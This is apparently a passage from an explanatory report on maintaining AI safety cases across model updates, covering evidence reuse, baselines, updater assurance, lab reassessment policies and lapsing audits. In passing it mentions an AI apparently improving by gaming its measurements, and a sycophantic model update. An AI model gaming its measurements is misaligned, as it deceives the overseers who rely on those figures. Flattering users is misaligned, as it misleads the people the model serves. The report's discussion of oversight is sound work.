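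| Patients resemble those in the tests | Monthly count finds under 1% are newborns | The hospital's patients | Collect new test cases |

The last claim is the first to fail, when the monthly count passes 1% even though nobody has changed any software. The hospital has nurses calculate rates by hand on the new ward while the developer collects newborns' records, adds some of them to the training data and fine-tunes the model. This produces version 8 of the weights, and the software marks every claim that depends on version 7.

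Version 8 makes one serious error in 600 test cases from newborns, which is enough to show an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence. But it makes 26 errors on the 2,000 adult cases, too many to support the claim about adults. The old version made only 12, which was few enough. The developer can train the model again, or release version 8 only on the new ward and keep version 7 everywhere else. The second option is quicker, but the safety case must then also claim that the server never sends a patient's data to the wrong model.

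The software can mark the claim that rests on the trial with nurses for review, but a person has to judge whether the trial still supports it. The nurses may have easily spotted version 7's mistakes if most were rates ten times too high. If version 8 tends to be wrong by 30%, the old trial is weak evidence that nurses will notice its mistakes.

The software also can't mark a claim if nobody recorded what it depends on. If someone had recorded only that the nurse trial used screen design 2, the claim would have kept its approval. An impact analysis under IEC 61508 has the same weakness.

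Maintaining these links can make security updates quicker. *Remote and agile improvement of industrial control and safety systems processes* proposes a continuously updated safety case for industrial plants, partly because engineers have to deal with new cyber threats before they become safety threats. If the hospital has to patch its server urgently, its engineers can use the links to make a starting list of claims to check.

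### Reusing evidence after retraining

In the example, the developer repeated every test of the model but kept the pharmacists' check of the old data. Engineers disagree about how much earlier evidence they can safely keep.

Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, says that any change to the training data, the algorithm or the training process probably requires complete revalidation of the model, because even the order of the training examples can significantly affect the result. Adelard would put all of these under configuration control, along with the test data and the finished model. It warns that keeping the justification up to date may be feasible only for systems that change very little.

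In 2023, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues argued in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that assurance work should be proportional to the change. They took the idea from transfer learning, in which a developer freezes most of a neural network and retrains only some layers. They had already helped develop AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. Transfer assurance aims to repeat only the parts of AMLAS that a change affects.

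It works in three stages. Engineers build the model and its safety case, then create a monitor for each assumption in the case that could stop being true. If developers trained a speech recogniser on adult voices, for example, a monitor should detect when a child is speaking. When a monitor raises an alarm, people assess what it means for the safety case. They may restrict how the system is used, as the hospital did on its new ward. If they decide to retrain the model, they plan the retraining and the re-assessment together to limit the amount of both.

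Adelard and the York researchers disagree less than they seem to, because a developer can keep the evidence that old training examples have the right answers and still test the whole model again. Transfer assurance is harder to justify if engineers want to skip tests because most of the network is frozen. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, training only a small set of added weights still caused substantial leakage. Picardi and colleagues also say they don't yet have a strategy for partly assuring models that learn incrementally.

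### Comparing with an earlier version

Another approach is to argue from a comparison. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, offer several reusable outlines for safety arguments, including a "continuous-evolution pattern" for systems that change often. Its main claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. Four things support this:

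- The developer followed a formal change-control procedure.
- Safety tests found no statistically significant decline from the previous version.
- Safety performance indicators have stayed within limits set in advance.
- Records confirm that someone revalidated and approved the updated safety case.

Zhang, Wu and Qian warned that a small release test can easily miss a decline between versions, so it is safer to require evidence that any decline is within a set limit. The developer should also compare each version with a fixed baseline, to catch slow declines.

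Lee and colleagues tried a related outline on a pilot system for evaluating government tenders, in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. In a trial with 200 synthetic tenders, the average inconsistency was 3.0% between two humans and 2.8% between a human and the model. That difference is less than half a tender, so the trial supports the claim that the two arrangements perform about equally, but not that the model is better. The trial compared a model with people, not a new version with an old one, so the continuous-evolution pattern remains untested.

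Lee and colleagues point out that the owner of the tender system may have no control over the supplier's updates to the model. Many buyers of AI will have the same problem. A hospital that rents a model, for example, can link its evidence to a version only if the supplier identifies the version and gives notice before replacing it.

Eide and Holt would compare the current system with a fixed certified baseline. In ARC-2, this baseline is a region, *B*, containing all the approved states of the system. If *S*(*t*) is the system's state at time *t*, the compliance measure is

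Δ(*t*) = the distance from *S*(*t*) to the nearest point in *B*

The distance is zero while the system stays inside the region. If the approved range for the error rate is up to 1% and the current rate is 1.3%, the distance on that measure is 0.3 percentage points. Eide and Holt would measure changes in the model and in the robot's cognitive abilities, performance at work and surroundings.

They respond differently to a change in the robot than to a change in its surroundings. If the robot has drifted too far, its operator restricts what it may do, re-evaluates it or suspends it. If the surroundings have changed, as with the hospital's new ward, the baseline no longer fits even if the robot works exactly as before, so the robot needs recertification or a new definition of where it may work. When engineers set a new baseline, the tests must include any confirmed failure that led to it, so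 that old faults stay on record.

ARC-2 also reduces the robot's permissions automatically when drift is confirmed, but only people can expand them, because an apparent improvement might come from easier tasks or from gaming the measurements. These rules are sensible, but Eide and Holt have no data from deployed robots. They also have not set thresholds or fully specified how to combine such different measurements into a distance.

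### Learning from use

In *Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering*, Johansson and Koopman (2022) propose updating the engineering practices as well as the safety case. They would start with a deployment that is safe enough, then use feedback from the field to learn which practices make vehicles safer. Engineers would trace each claim in the safety case to the practices behind it and to what happened on the road. Future standards could then drop practices that don't help and add others.

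Les Chambers, an experienced engineer, objected to this proposal. Johansson and Koopman had written that nobody knows exactly how safety standards improve safety. Chambers (2025), in *Road to Damascus moment in Functional safety engineering*, replied that he did know. In his experience, customers write the standards into large contracts, and companies then have to do what textbooks already recommend, such as independent testing. He also doubted that indicators would work for a self-driving car, whose requirements may exist only as thousands of hours of video. Koopman had also urged caution in an earlier message in the same discussion, saying he didn't want engineers to adopt new methods for life-critical systems without knowing why they should work, and then spend decades learning from accidents.

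Field feedback is also slow when the harm is rare. Suppose the hospital claims in its safety case that fewer than one infusion in 100,000 results in a serious overdose. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 infusions without a serious overdose. If the hospitals using the model give 50,000 infusions between updates, no version will be in use long enough to produce that evidence.

Picardi and colleagues suggest counting events that tend to come before accidents, such as emergency stops or a self-driving car handing control back to its driver. The hospital could count how often nurses reject a suggested rate. Rejections happen often enough to compare two versions, but fewer rejections could mean either that the model has improved or that nurses have stopped checking it.

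None of these four proposals comes with results from maintaining a real system's safety case through an update:

| Proposal | What carries over between versions | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer assurance | Evidence that the change doesn't affect | Illustrative examples |
| Continuous-evolution pattern | The previous version's test results, for comparison | A trial of a different outline, on tenders |
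| Delta-based compliance | A fixed certified baseline | None |
| Continuous learning in safety engineering | What field experience teaches about engineering practices | A proposal for future standards |

Researchers have tried some related methods. *Continuous Engineering for Trustworthy Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* describes a European project, FOCETA, that applied repeated cycles of design, simulation and monitored use to three automotive and medical systems. But Nouri's *The DevSafeOps dilemma* reviews research on the rapid development of self-driving cars and concludes that several open questions must be resolved before such development can be safe.

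### Assuring the updater

If a model changes every few hours, people can't review even the affected part of its safety case each time. The developer could instead make a safety case for the updater, the process that collects data and trains, tests and releases new versions. The main claim might be that no more than one harmful version a year reaches patients, and that none stays in use for more than two days.

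*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes something similar for robots. It proposes six levels of trustworthiness, from T0 to T5. At T5, operators have a controlled process for deciding whether the existing evidence still justifies what they allow the robot to do, and they remove permissions when it doesn't. A robot can lose its level if evidence expires or monitoring stops.

A safety case for an updater would need evidence about each part of the process:

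| Part | Useful evidence | What the evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Records of where examples came from, checks of their answers, limits on any one user's influence | An attacker with many accounts |
| Release tests | The share of deliberately damaged models that the tests reject | Faults nobody thought to plant |
| Monitoring | The time it took to notice past or planted faults | Harm that users don't notice or report |
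| Rollback | Timed drills in which staff restore an old version | Harm already done |

A developer could check its release tests by damaging 29 copies of the model in different ways and running the tests on each. If the tests reject all 29, the developer can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of faults like these. If 5% of candidate versions are harmful and the tests miss one in ten of those, one candidate in 200 will be harmful and pass. A developer with 200 candidates a year should expect one harmful release. If monitoring and rollback take two days in total, a harmful version will be in use for about two days a year.

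The accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the planted faults represent real ones. OpenAI's release tests in April 2025 didn't measure sycophancy, and planting 29 faults of other kinds would not have revealed that gap.

The updater also changes, as when Cursor altered Composer's reward. Evidence about how often the old updater produced harmful versions may not apply to the new one, so the updater needs its own baseline and change control. This approach saves work only if the updater changes much less often than the model.

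One objection is that a sound process can still release a bad version, and the safety of the previous 311 versions doesn't help a patient harmed by version 312. Johansson and Koopman's doubts strengthen this objection. If engineers can't say how well good practices predict safety in ordinary software, a well-run updater may be weak evidence that any particular model is safe.

One reply is that reviewing each version separately also fails to stop some bad releases, such as OpenAI's sycophantic update and version 5.10.2 of the Ivenix pump's software. It is fairer to compare how many harmful versions each approach lets through and how long they stay in use.

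A developer can run the release tests on every version and also use evidence about the updater to help judge how much to trust a pass. A pass is stronger evidence if the same tests have caught nearly every planted fault.

Neither reply is enough if a single bad version could do enormous harm before anyone noticed. An updater's safety case mostly limits how often harmful versions appear and how long they last, so something else has to limit the damage each one can do. The pump's fixed cut-off does this for some overdoses. Similarly, Adelard would allow models that learn continuously only where the rest of the system can tolerate anything the AI might do in future. A chatbot that gives medical advice has no equivalent of the cut-off, so its developer has a stronger reason to have people review each major version.

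### Which changes trigger a new evaluation

Developers of the most capable models don't repeat every safety evaluation after every change. Their own policies and the rules that apply to them set out which changes require new evaluation.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every new frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the change means the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply. It applies to smaller updates if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

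Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set numerical thresholds for reassessing models. It required a comprehensive assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last one assessed this way, defined as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better training methods. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements also triggered an assessment. Anthropic has since replaced that version of the policy, but the six-month rule was a simple way to deal with many small changes that would never trigger a review individually.

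The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a maintained safety case. It applies to the most capable models. A developer that signs it must explain why a model's risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. The developer must update its report if something materially undermines the explanation, such as further training, new tools, more computing power when the model answers, a serious incident, or new reasons to doubt the original tests. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. Even without such a change, it must normally update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

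California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, the largest developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what qualifies, so two companies could make the same change and only one would have to report it.

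OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies require new evaluations mostly when a model becomes more capable. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals without making it more capable, so such an update might not trigger a new evaluation under either policy. The EU code is better in this respect because it also treats material changes in how a model tends to behave as a trigger.

### Audits that lapse

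An outside auditor's findings can also go out of date. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors with access to confidential information should check leading AI companies' safety and security claims. They warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them, and users change how they use them.

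They would therefore have auditors attach explicit assumptions to each finding, and the finding would automatically lapse when a key assumption stopped being true. For example, a finding that a model refuses nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks might apply only to a particular set of weights and filters, and only while customers can't fine-tune the model.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine slow-moving matters, such as a company's management and safety culture, in depth at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. Software would continuously monitor things that change quickly, including the model's responses and settings. The audit would cover the company's safety practices as a whole, so it could also provide some of the evidence for an updater's safety case.

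A finding can lapse on time only if the auditor learns that something has changed. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, so a company could keep an outdated finding in force by staying silent about a change. Automated monitoring of a public chatbot might detect a new version, but it would not detect changes to a model the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use too, which would require much deeper access. The two highest levels, at which auditors would rely least on the company's word, are not yet feasible.
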